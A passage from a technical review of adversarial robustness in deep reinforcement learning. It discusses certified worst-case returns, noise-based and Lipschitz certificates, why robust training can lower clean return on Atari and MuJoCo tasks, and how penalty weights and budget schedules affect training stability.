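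They also define two measures of return. To compute the absolute worst-case reward, one uses the bounds to list every action the adversary might induce at the current state, follows each one, repeats this until the episode ends, and takes the lowest total. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, this total is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case return, because the lists contain every action the adversary can induce and perhaps some it can't. The number of action sequences can double at every uncertified step, so 80 such steps can produce about $10^{24}$ sequences.

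The greedy worst-case reward follows only one sequence:

1. At the current state, compute the $Q$-values and their lower and upper limits.
2. Find the highest lower limit and discard every action whose upper limit is below it. Such an action cannot rank first at any allowed observation.
3. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the lowest $Q$-value at the true state.
4. Add the reward, move to the next state and repeat until the episode ends.

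In the earlier example, three actions had $Q$-values of 10, 9.8 and 4. With bounds of ±1, the highest lower limit is 9 and the worst action's upper limit is 5, so the procedure discards that action and takes the one worth 9.8. With bounds of ±3, the worst action's upper limit equals the highest lower limit, 7, so the procedure keeps that action and takes it.

The greedy procedure's result can be higher than the true worst case because ordinary $Q$-values do not account for later attacks. Suppose an adversary can make the car turn left, with a $Q$-value of 9, or right, with a $Q$-value of 8. Turning right leads to an open road and a return of 8. Turning left leads to a narrow bridge, where the next false reading sends the car into the river, for a return of −100. The greedy procedure chooses the right turn because its $Q$-value is lower, and so gives 8 instead of −100. Inaccurate $Q$-values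 can cause the same error.

The result can also be too low if loose bounds leave an action in the set that no real perturbation could induce. The greedy worst-case reward therefore estimates the worst-case return but is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures for a RADIAL agent over the first 80 steps of Freeway, counting only whether the agent scored its first point. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, apparently in units of 1/255, the measures agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too high in the other three. This agreement is encouraging, but the greedy choice has few chances to go wrong in a test with only 80 steps and a yes-or-no outcome.

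The same paper's Atari results show how far the measures can diverge. The rate and the greedy reward in the table are for a budget of 1/255.

| Game and agent | Certification rate | Greedy worst-case reward | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 0.894 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 1.000 | 30 | 30 | 27.65 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 0.998 | 33.25 | 33.35 | 29.1 |
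| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 0.602 | 0 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 0.994 | 45,770 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

On Pong, the SA agent had a perfect rate at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255. RADIAL had a lower rate but kept the maximum score at 5/255, though the longer PGD attack described earlier defeated it too at this budget. Oikarinen and colleagues cite Pong and Freeway as evidence that the greedy reward is a better indicator than the rate. But both agents have a greedy reward of 21 on Pong, so it does not predict the difference at 5/255 either.

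On RoadRunner, the SA agent had a greedy reward of 0 but kept 44,300 under PGD. The bounds left about 40 per cent of its actions uncertified, and the greedy procedure took the worst one available each time. PGD may have missed a far more damaging attack, or the bounds may have been too loose, and these figures are not enough to tell which. The gap was extreme for an ordinary A3C agent on Pong, which had a greedy reward of −21 but a return of 21 under PGD at the same budget.

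### Certifying the return by adding noise

Kumar and colleagues certify the return without certifying any single action. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy uses it. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode,

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \;\le\; B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. It can save this budget for critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong.

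Suppose the smoothed agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, its probability of success is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. If $p$ is 95 per cent, the guarantee is 74 per cent at $B = \sigma$ and 36 per cent at $B = 2\sigma$.

The idea comes from image classifiers, where an attack shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, most noisy inputs could have come from either the clean or the attacked image. In reinforcement learning, the adversary can watch how the agent reacts to the noise at one step and adapt its next perturbation. The noise over a whole episode is then no longer a shifted bell curve, so the proof for classifiers fails. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds, because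 even the worst adaptive adversary does no more damage than one that uses its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the loss equals the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions about the task.

To certify an average return, they apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combine the results. They estimate these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, and the guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence. The number of episodes limits how strong the guarantee can be. Even if an agent succeeded in all 10,000, the data would support a $p$ of only about 0.9997, and the guarantee would fall to 50 per cent at $B = 3.4\sigma$.

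On Cartpole and a one-round version of Pong, smoothed agents had higher certified average returns than undefended agents actually achieved under attack. For a full game of Pong, which ends when a player reaches 21 points, the certificate was useless. The formula assumes that one perturbation may affect all later rewards, but each round of Pong is almost independent of the previous ones. An adversary needs a larger total budget to spoil 20 or more rounds, but the agent can't tolerate that much more noise.

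The budget also makes these certificates hard to compare with the Atari results for SA and RADIAL. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has a Euclidean length of 84/255, or 0.33. Over a 100-step round of Pong, the combined length is $B = 3.3$. By the ceiling above, even a 50 per cent guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96, almost the full range from black to white. Policy smoothing therefore certifies the return only against a much weaker adversary than the one in the standard Atari tests.

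### Certifying SA and RADIAL agents with noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied noise-based certificates to existing agents, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. For single actions, they average each $Q$-value over many noisy copies of the observation and let the agent choose the action with the highest average. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change under any perturbation of straight-line length up to

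$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.6$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, this radius is 0.013. A perturbation that changes every pixel by one brightness level has a length of 0.33, about 26 times the radius. More noise raises the first factor but tends to bring the two averages closer together.

For the return, they give a bound on percentiles. Here the adversary has a budget of $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile without one, where

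$$p' = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\bigr).$$

If $\epsilon\sqrt H = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack. For an episode four times as long, this bound falls to the 2nd percentile. Wu and colleagues state the result for a fixed sequence of perturbations, but the policy smoothing theorem, with $B = \epsilon\sqrt H$, gives the same formula for an adaptive adversary.

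A third method gives an absolute limit in deterministic environments. It resembles the absolute worst-case reward, but uses the noise-based radii instead of interval bounds. Its search starts with a budget of zero and gradually raises it, adding a branch whenever another action becomes possible.

RADIAL had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and the bound-trained SA agent had the strongest on Pong. There, the search produced non-trivial limits only for small budgets and little noise. Some agents with identical returns under PGD had very different certificates. The certificates apply to the noisy or noise-averaged versions of these agents, not to the originals.

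### A certificate for risk-averse users

A guarantee on the average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $R$ is the return. A more negative $\beta$ gives bad episodes more weight. For example, one policy always has a return of 8, while another has a return of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and −10 in the tenth. Both average 8, but at $\beta = -0.2$ the second policy scores only 0.75.

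The method bounds how far an attack can shift the distribution of whole episodes, then finds the worst distribution within that bound. One version measures the shift by total variation distance, for which the bound is $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$. Li and colleagues derive this bound by assuming that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, but it also holds for an adversary that spreads its budget over many steps. This follows from the policy-smoothing theorem, which bounds the change in the probability of any event over an episode. The largest change the theorem allows equals the total variation bound.

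The experiments used Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance task, with an error probability of 0.01 for the sampling. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified limits, but only up to a point. On Lunar Lander, the limits rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues use the maintenance task to explain this pattern. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. An overcautious policy, however, pays for needless repairs.

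They report that the advantage was clearest at large budgets, which went up to 1. On Lunar Lander the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the limit on the distance is already 0.997 at a budget of 0.3. A valid certificate must then allow for an attack that changes almost every episode. The comparison is more informative at small budgets, because at large ones a certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest return possible in the task.

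### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz limit built into the network holds for every input, so it can certify actions in untested states too. If changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can move each $Q$-value by at most $L\epsilon$, the top action cannot change when its $Q$-value exceeds the next highest by more than $2L\epsilon$. With $L = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a gap of more than 0.1 is enough. Checking the gap takes one pass through the network.

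Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, derive a limit on the loss of return. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate an expert's recorded actions. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, their theorem limits the value lost to an adversary with budget $\epsilon$ to $\alpha L \epsilon$. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$,

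$$\alpha = \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This certificate has the same weakness as the SA performance bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, it is informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01. The paper calls its estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant a loose upper bound, which makes the condition harder to meet.

For deterministic policies, the theorem also requires a smooth environment, in which a small change in the action changes the distribution of next states only slightly, as measured by total variation distance. The MuJoCo simulator doesn't meet this requirement because it computes a single next state from each state and action. If two actions lead to even slightly different next states, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the deterministic walking policies in the paper's experiments. A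 version based on the distance between the next states themselves might cover them.

### Untested states

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for methods like theirs. They consider it misleading because such training "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". The training loss bounds the network's output only at states in the training data, and the certification rate applies only to the tested episodes.

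An agent could instead compute bounds around each observation it receives during use. If no observation within $\epsilon$ of the reported one would change the action, then the true observation, which lies within that distance, leads to the same action. This proves that the attack did not change the action at that step, but not that the action was good. On an unfamiliar road, the car could steer into a wall and the certificate would still be valid. A global Lipschitz limit does not guarantee good actions either.

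Policy smoothing comes closer to a guarantee for untested states. Its certificate concerns the return itself, so it covers new episodes, including any states that an attack leads to. But the new episodes must come from the same environment as the 10,000 sampled ones.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

A certificate also does not cover changes larger than its budget. Rotating an image by a few degrees or shifting it by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, which is a far larger change than a budget of 1/255 allows. Korkmaz tested whether agents trained to resist small perturbations also resist such changes. The experiments compared ordinary, SA and RADIAL agents on BankHeist and Pong, with ten runs for each result.

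The first comparison used fixed settings that severely harmed the ordinary agents. The table gives the share of the possible return that each agent lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Change | BankHeist: SA | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
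| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Nearly every agent's performance collapsed, so most of these results cannot be used to rank the methods. The clearest exception favours the SA penalty, because blur barely lowered the SA agent's score on BankHeist.

The evidence for ordinary training comes from a second comparison, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings, ordinary agents lost less performance than robustly trained ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent.

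If these numbers are brightness levels out of 255, as the other settings suggest, the collapse is unsurprising. The range begins at about three times the training budget, and the SA agent on Pong already failed under PGD at 5/255. The ordinary agent's result is more striking. PGD can defeat such agents by changing pixels by a single brightness level in a pattern computed to mislead them, yet a much larger uniform change hardly affected this one.

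Korkmaz concludes that training agents to withstand small worst-case perturbations can make them less robust to natural changes. The proposed explanation is that this training protects against fine-grained patterns but leaves agents more exposed to changes in broad image features. The supporting analysis measures which spatial frequencies each change affects but doesn't test whether those frequencies cause the failures. The results cover only two games and two training methods, so they show that the trade-off can occur but not how common it is.

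Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only one kind of robustness, and name brightness and contrast changes as targets for future work. A uniform brightness change depends on one number, so its effect may be easier to bound than the effect of independent changes to 7,056 pixels, but a certificate for brightness changes would not cover rotations.

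## Why robust training can lower clean return

Robust training can lower clean return because, in some tasks, no policy has both the highest clean return and a high worst-case return. In other tasks, such a policy exists but training doesn't find it.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

The three-state example from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues is a task of the first type. The states form a circle, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state.

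The best ordinary policy moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100 in every state. The adversary defeats it by reporting state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The agent then makes the wrong choice every time and earns nothing.

This attack works against the six deterministic policies that use both actions. The other two deterministic policies ignore the observation, as do the random policies in the table, so an attack can't lower their values. Zhang and colleagues give the table's first three rows, and the last two follow from the same equations.

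| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.95 | 59 | 70 | 65 |

In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy reaches 50 from every state. Randomness helps because the agent needs both actions but cannot rely on the observation to choose between them.

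No policy is best from every state. Such a policy would need a value of 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay there whatever state the adversary reported, including state 1. It would then also stay when it really was in state 1, and earn nothing from there. The last two rows show a milder form of the same trade-off. A best policy does exist for any fixed starting state.

The conflict depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembers its rewards could begin by staying once. If it earns 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If it earns nothing, it is in state 1 and should move on once, then stay. Its value is at least 99 whatever the adversary reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest future work on policies that use past observations.

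### When the ordinary optimum is also robust

In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that the conflict disappears under one assumption, which they call the consistency assumption: no allowed perturbation changes the optimal action. If $Q^*$ is the action-value under the best ordinary policy, the assumption is that

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

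If the best ordinary policy takes an optimal action at every step, whatever the adversary reports, it is also the best robust policy. It keeps its full value under attack, and no other policy can do better, because an attacked policy behaves like some ordinary policy and so cannot exceed the ordinary optimum.

Pong with a budget of 1/255 is plausibly a task where robust training need not lower clean return. If the ball moves by one pixel, some pixels change from the background colour to the ball's colour, which is a much larger change than the adversary can make. Every allowed observation therefore still shows where the ball is. The bound-trained SA agent described earlier achieved the maximum return of 21 and had a certificate for every action in its tests.

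The assumption that small perturbations leave the best action unchanged fails in the grid world with traps, where the adversary can report a neighbouring cell in which a different action is best. In tasks where the state varies continuously, the assumption can rarely hold in every state. If a car should steer left at one position and right at another, the best action must switch somewhere in between, and near that point a small error in the observed position is enough to change which action appears best.

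Li and colleagues accept that there are exceptions but argue that they are rare. They prove that every exception lies within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie or where $Q^*$ jumps. For states with $d$ coordinates, they estimate the size of this set at around $\epsilon^d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large. This estimate is right only if the ties and jumps are isolated points. In two or more dimensions, it takes a whole boundary to separate a region where left is best from one where right is best, and the set of states within $\epsilon$ of a boundary shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

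This set can be very large when the state has many coordinates. Suppose a state consists of 100 independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their sum exceeds 50. The sum has a standard deviation of 2.9, and an adversary with a budget of 0.05 per number can shift it by up to 5. The adversary can therefore move the sum across 50 in about 92 per cent of states, and the assumption fails in all of them.

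However, many exceptions do little harm. Suppose that a perturbation within the budget never changes any $Q^*$ value by more than $c$. The best action at the false observation is then at most $2c$ worse than the best action at the true state, and the total loss is at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. When an agent balances a pole, for example, the best push switches direction around the upright position, where a good agent spends most of its time, but a wrong push there usually does little harm. The damaging exceptions occur where $Q^*$ changes abruptly, as at the edge of a trap or beside a wall.

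To support the assumption that attacks leave the optimal action unchanged, Li and colleagues show Atari frames in which an attack changes a DQN agent's action but, in their view, not the optimal one. Nobody knows $Q^*$ for these games, so such examples cannot test the assumption directly. In a follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues make the assumption true by definition, restricting the adversary to observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. They argue that this restriction makes a negligible difference in complex tasks, but a real attacker does not have to respect it. The case for the assumption is therefore fairly good for Atari at small perturbation budgets but weak for walking robots, whose states vary continuously.

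Even where the assumption holds, the best robust policy may be hard to compute. The earlier equation for $\tilde V$ evaluates a fixed policy, and applying it repeatedly always converges. Li and colleagues study a version in which the policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate. $Q^*$ solves this equation under their assumption, but applying the equation need not bring two sets of estimates closer together, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch the chosen action.

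### Controlling the largest error

If the best ordinary policy is robust, the fragility of DQN agents trained to find it is puzzling. Li and colleagues argue that these agents are fragile because ordinary training keeps the error in the $Q$-values small only on average, and an adversary looks for the places where it is large.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the adversary can shift the observed state by up to 0.05. The network's $Q$-values are exact except in ten evenly spaced strips, each 0.0001 wide, where an error of 2 makes the wrong action rank first. The strips cover a thousandth of the range, so the average error is only 0.002 and the clean return hardly drops. But every state is within 0.05 of a strip, so the adversary can make the agent choose the wrong action in any state.

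Li and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average error is, even if the errors are squared or raised to higher powers before averaging. Limiting the largest error does prevent it, because if no $Q$-value is wrong by more than $\delta$, the wrong action can rank first only where the true gap is at most $2\delta$. In their example, the states open to attack then lie in a region about $2\epsilon$ wide around a switching point, where a perturbation changes the optimal action itself.

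An algorithm can't measure the distance to $Q^*$ during training because $Q^*$ is unknown, but it can measure the Bellman error, the difference between a $Q$-value and its target. If the largest Bellman error over all states and actions is $b$, no $Q$-value is wrong by more than $b/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest Bellman error of 0.01 still allows a $Q$-value to be wrong by 1, so the limit on the Bellman error has to be strict.

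CAR-DQN (Consistent Adversarial Robust DQN) minimises an approximation to the largest Bellman error as its only objective, instead of adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The 2025 paper adds CAR-PPO, which applies the same idea to the distance between policies. Li and colleagues report that the CAR methods perform well with and without attacks.

An SA penalty would also detect the strips, because it uses the worst nearby observation at every state. But the penalty can make a wrong choice harder to correct, whereas the Bellman error compares each value with a target based on rewards. In principle, CAR-DQN should therefore lose less clean return.

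### Maximin training and its traps

Training can also fail to find a good robust policy even when one exists. Gradient methods stop at stationary points, where no small change improves the objective. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) argues that strong adversaries create extra stationary points whose policies are robust but perform poorly.

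The paper compares ordinary PPO with maximin training, which tries to maximise the return under the strongest adversary:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi \circ \nu},$$

where $\pi \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on the observations that $\nu$ reports. Pure maximin training does not include the ordinary PPO loss. Its clean return was 32 per cent lower than PPO's on Hopper, 55 per cent lower on Walker2d, 68 per cent lower on Ant and 72 per cent lower on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid it barely learned, with a clean return of 551 against 5,227 for PPO.

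A toy example with two states and two actions, A and B, shows how robust training can lower clean return. The adversary may report either state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

- In state 1, A costs 0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3. B costs only 0.1 but almost always leaves the agent in state 1.
- In state 2, both actions earn 0.5. A keeps the agent there with probability 0.8, while B almost always sends it back to state 1.

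A is the best action in both states, so the consistency assumption holds. Always choosing A has an average value of 1.03 over the two starting states, with or without an attack. Always choosing B has an average value of −0.65.

Starting from "always B", ordinary training can improve the policy in stages. The agent first learns to choose A in state 2, which keeps it there, and this makes A worth choosing in state 1 despite its lower immediate reward. Under attack, the first stage makes the policy worse. The adversary swaps the two observations, so the agent accepts the lower reward for A in state 1 and then loses the benefit by choosing B in state 2. The swap would have no effect if the agent raised the probability of A equally in both states, but its average value would then fall to about −0.94 before rising. "Always B" is therefore a stationary point for maximin training but not for ordinary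 training. Under maximin training, about a third of starting policies end up there.

### Weakening the adversary

The paper proposes bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO) as a remedy. BARPO's adversary picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, measured by KL divergence, rather than the one that most lowers the return. The SA regulariser uses the same observation but penalises the change, whereas BARPO applies the PPO objective there so that actions that turned out well become more probable at the false observation too.

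The next table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 agents. The last two columns show each method with the ordinary PPO loss added. The figures for maximin with the PPO loss are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Task | PPO | Maximin | BARPO | Maximin + PPO loss | BARPO + PPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,700 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
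| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,210 / 2,500 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 5,000 / 1,090 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,390 / 1,190 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Without the PPO loss, the weaker adversary raised the clean return by 75 to 156 per cent compared with maximin training. It also more than doubled the lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. An agent trained against the strongest adversary can therefore end up less robust, because it never learns to do the task well.

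These results fit the idea of traps but do not prove it. In the PPO implementation of maximin training, the search picks a false observation separately for each sampled action, so the training, like RADIAL's loss, is more pessimistic than any real attack. BARPO weakens the adversary, but it also removes this extra pessimism, because its false observation depends only on the state. Either change could explain the improvement.

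The theoretical argument for BARPO's adversary is also incomplete. The paper proves that an attack found by gradient descent on the return, if it changes the policy, causes a loss at least proportional to the KL divergence. The theorem does not cover an attack chosen to maximise the KL divergence, and such an attack may change the action greatly without doing harm.

### How far this applies to penalties

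The maximin loss for PPO is close to RADIAL's but uses a search instead of guaranteed bounds. RADIAL also keeps the ordinary loss, as the other penalty methods do.

The table suggests that adding the PPO loss makes a large difference to clean return. With it, maximin training kept at least 90 per cent of PPO's clean return on every task. The SA agents in the same experiments had clean returns close to or above PPO's. Penalties should therefore not be expected to reduce clean return by 70 per cent. BARPO with the PPO loss had a slightly lower average clean return than the SA agents, but its lowest return was higher on every task.

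A heavily weighted robustness term can bring back the loss of clean return. On HalfCheetah, raising the weight of BARPO's robustness term from 0.1 to 1 lowered the clean return from 5,133 to 3,843 and raised the lowest return from 749 to 3,436.

### Loose bounds, useful reactions and large budgets

Penalties can also lower clean return through loose bounds, which can restrict the policy unnecessarily. In the December 2025 experiments, RADIAL had a lower clean return than maximin training with the PPO loss on all four tasks, with the largest gap, 40 per cent, on Walker2d. The main difference between the two losses is that RADIAL uses bounds and maximin training uses search. This suggests that loose bounds were a cause, although the training lengths and penalty weights also differed.

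However, bounds do not always reduce clean return. The bound version of SA-DQN had a lower clean return than the search version in Freeway but a much higher one in RoadRunner.

A penalty can also suppress reactions that the task requires. Suppose a car should correct its steering by 3 degrees for every metre it is off centre. Its position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the budget is 0.5 metres. If the policy steers by $k$ degrees per metre, the average squared steering error plus an SA-style penalty with weight $\lambda$ is

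$$(k-3)^2 + \lambda\,(0.5k)^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } k = \frac{3}{1+0.25\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the car steers by 2.4 degrees per metre off centre, so it under-steers by a fifth even when its position reading is exact. It is also less robust on average, as its mean squared error under attack rises from 2.25 to 2.95. At $k = 3$, the worst reading causes a steering error of 1.5 degrees wherever the car is. At $k = 2.4$, the error is 1.2 degrees plus 0.6 for every metre off centre, which exceeds 1.5 whenever the car is more than half a metre from the centre.

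If the policy also reacted to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky, removing that reaction would make the policy more robust without reducing its clean return. A moderate penalty can mostly remove such reactions, but a heavy one also weakens reactions that the agent needs.

An overly large budget causes a loss of clean return that better bounds or optimisation cannot prevent. Suppose a car must turn left at one position and right at another 0.8 metres away to avoid an obstacle. With a budget of half a metre, the adversary can report the midpoint in both cases, so a policy without memory cannot reliably choose the correct turn. It has to compromise or take another route, which may lower its clean return. If real position errors never exceed 0.1 metres, the car loses that return without any benefit.

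### Why clean return sometimes rises

Robust training also raised clean return on Humanoid in the December 2025 tests, as it had in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The median SA agent had a clean return of 6,315, compared with 5,227 for PPO, and BARPO with the PPO loss reached 6,615. The standard deviation between episodes was 963 for PPO and 12 for SA. This suggests that the PPO robot fell early in some episodes even without an attack, while the SA robot almost never did.

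Robust training could raise clean return by removing unnecessary reactions. Humanoid observations have more than 300 coordinates, so a network can easily learn to react to irrelevant details. Such reactions may do no harm in familiar states but make the robot stumble in slightly different ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that DDPG's clean return rose on Ant and Walker2d, which have relatively many coordinates. This fits the explanation, but they tested DDPG on only five tasks.

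The December 2025 paper links robustness to generalisation theoretically, through how sharply the objective curves around a stationary point. Its theorem for maximin training assumes a step size of at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature. With steps that large, each update overshoots the stationary point by at least the distance it started from, so training would not normally settle there, and the theorem does little to explain why real agents improve.

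Tuning may account for some smaller gains. When training runs vary widely, trying several penalty weights and keeping the best gives the penalised agent more chances of a lucky run. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain on Humanoid, where the later study tried only three weights and reported the median of 17 runs.

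## Training stability and the choice of penalty weight

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried to make agents robust by attacking them during training with an existing gradient attack, but most of the agents then performed very poorly. On Hopper, PPO had a clean return of 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 when the attack perturbed half of the training steps, and 6 when it perturbed all of them. The table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under their five test attacks.

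| Task and algorithm | Ordinary training | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 / 606 | 2,694 / 41 | 973 / 24 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 / 790 | 1,818 / 837 | 462 / 302 |

DQN did little better. Attacking half of the training frames in Pong lowered the agent's clean return from 21 to 10, and a PGD attack still reduced its return to the minimum of −21.

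The attack used to train the PPO agents was weak. Against ordinary PPO agents that had finished training, it lowered the return on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,589 and did not lower the return on Humanoid. PPO has no $Q$ critic, so the attack searched for the observation with the lowest predicted $V$, which need not lead to a harmful action. Such a weak attack can still prevent an untrained agent from learning.

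### How errors feed back

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, so a bad update also spoils the data for the next one. This doesn't happen to an image classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs, where the next batch is as informative as the last.

PPO collects 2,048 steps per batch on Hopper. If the robot stays upright for the full 1,000 steps of each episode, the batch contains about two episodes of walking. If a bad update makes it fall after 20 steps, the next batch contains about 100 falls and no information about walking. The value network then learns to predict the returns of a falling robot, and the policy can improve only what it does in the first 20 steps.

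Attacks during training make this spiral more likely because they spoil the agent's actions before it has learned the task. The attack on PPO also relied on the value network, which changes after every batch, so the agent had to adapt to a slightly different attack each time. DDPG did better when the attack perturbed half of its steps, perhaps because it learns from a memory of up to a million past steps, whereas PPO discards each batch after using it.

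With a penalty, the agent collects its data from exact observations and uses perturbed ones only in the loss. This removes the direct cause of the spiral, but too large a penalty can still start one by making the policy almost constant. A robot that hardly reacts to its own movements soon falls. Attack-driven training can also avoid the collapse, as the later ATLA agents did.

### Raising the budget gradually

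Zhang and colleagues introduced their penalties in stages.

| Method | Steps without a penalty | Steps with a rising budget | Steps at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d | 0 | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| SA-DDPG | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million | 4 million | 0.5 million |

The penalty is zero when the perturbation budget is zero. For PPO, it grows roughly with the square of the budget, because the shift in the policy's mean is about proportional to the budget and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that shift. At a tenth of the full budget, the penalty on a given network is about a hundredth of its full size. Raising the budget gradually therefore gives the network time to become less sensitive before the penalty becomes large.

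If training applied the full penalty to an ordinary agent all at once, the penalty could be far larger than PPO's ordinary loss. On Humanoid, the upper bound on the ordinary PPO agent's KL divergence was about 925,000. Even with a weight of 0.003, the smallest Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty would be about 2,800, whereas PPO's ordinary loss is usually around 1 or smaller when the advantages are normalised. The first updates would do almost nothing except make the policy less responsive to its observations.

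RADIAL-DQN starts from an agent that has completed ordinary training. Wu and Vorobeychik use a curriculum, a sequence of training phases with increasing perturbation budgets. They train several agents in each phase, start the next phase from the best of them, and skip phases that the agent can already handle. Liang and colleagues raise both the budget and the weight on the worst-case value in WocaR. In the DQN version, the weight rises more slowly than the budget.

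Some tasks also need changes to the learning algorithm's settings. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its network, which SA-DQN normally refreshes every 2,000 steps. On RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues refreshed it every 32,000 steps, which improved convergence. On BankHeist, even ordinary DQN did not converge reliably until they lowered its learning rate, so not all instability comes from the penalty.

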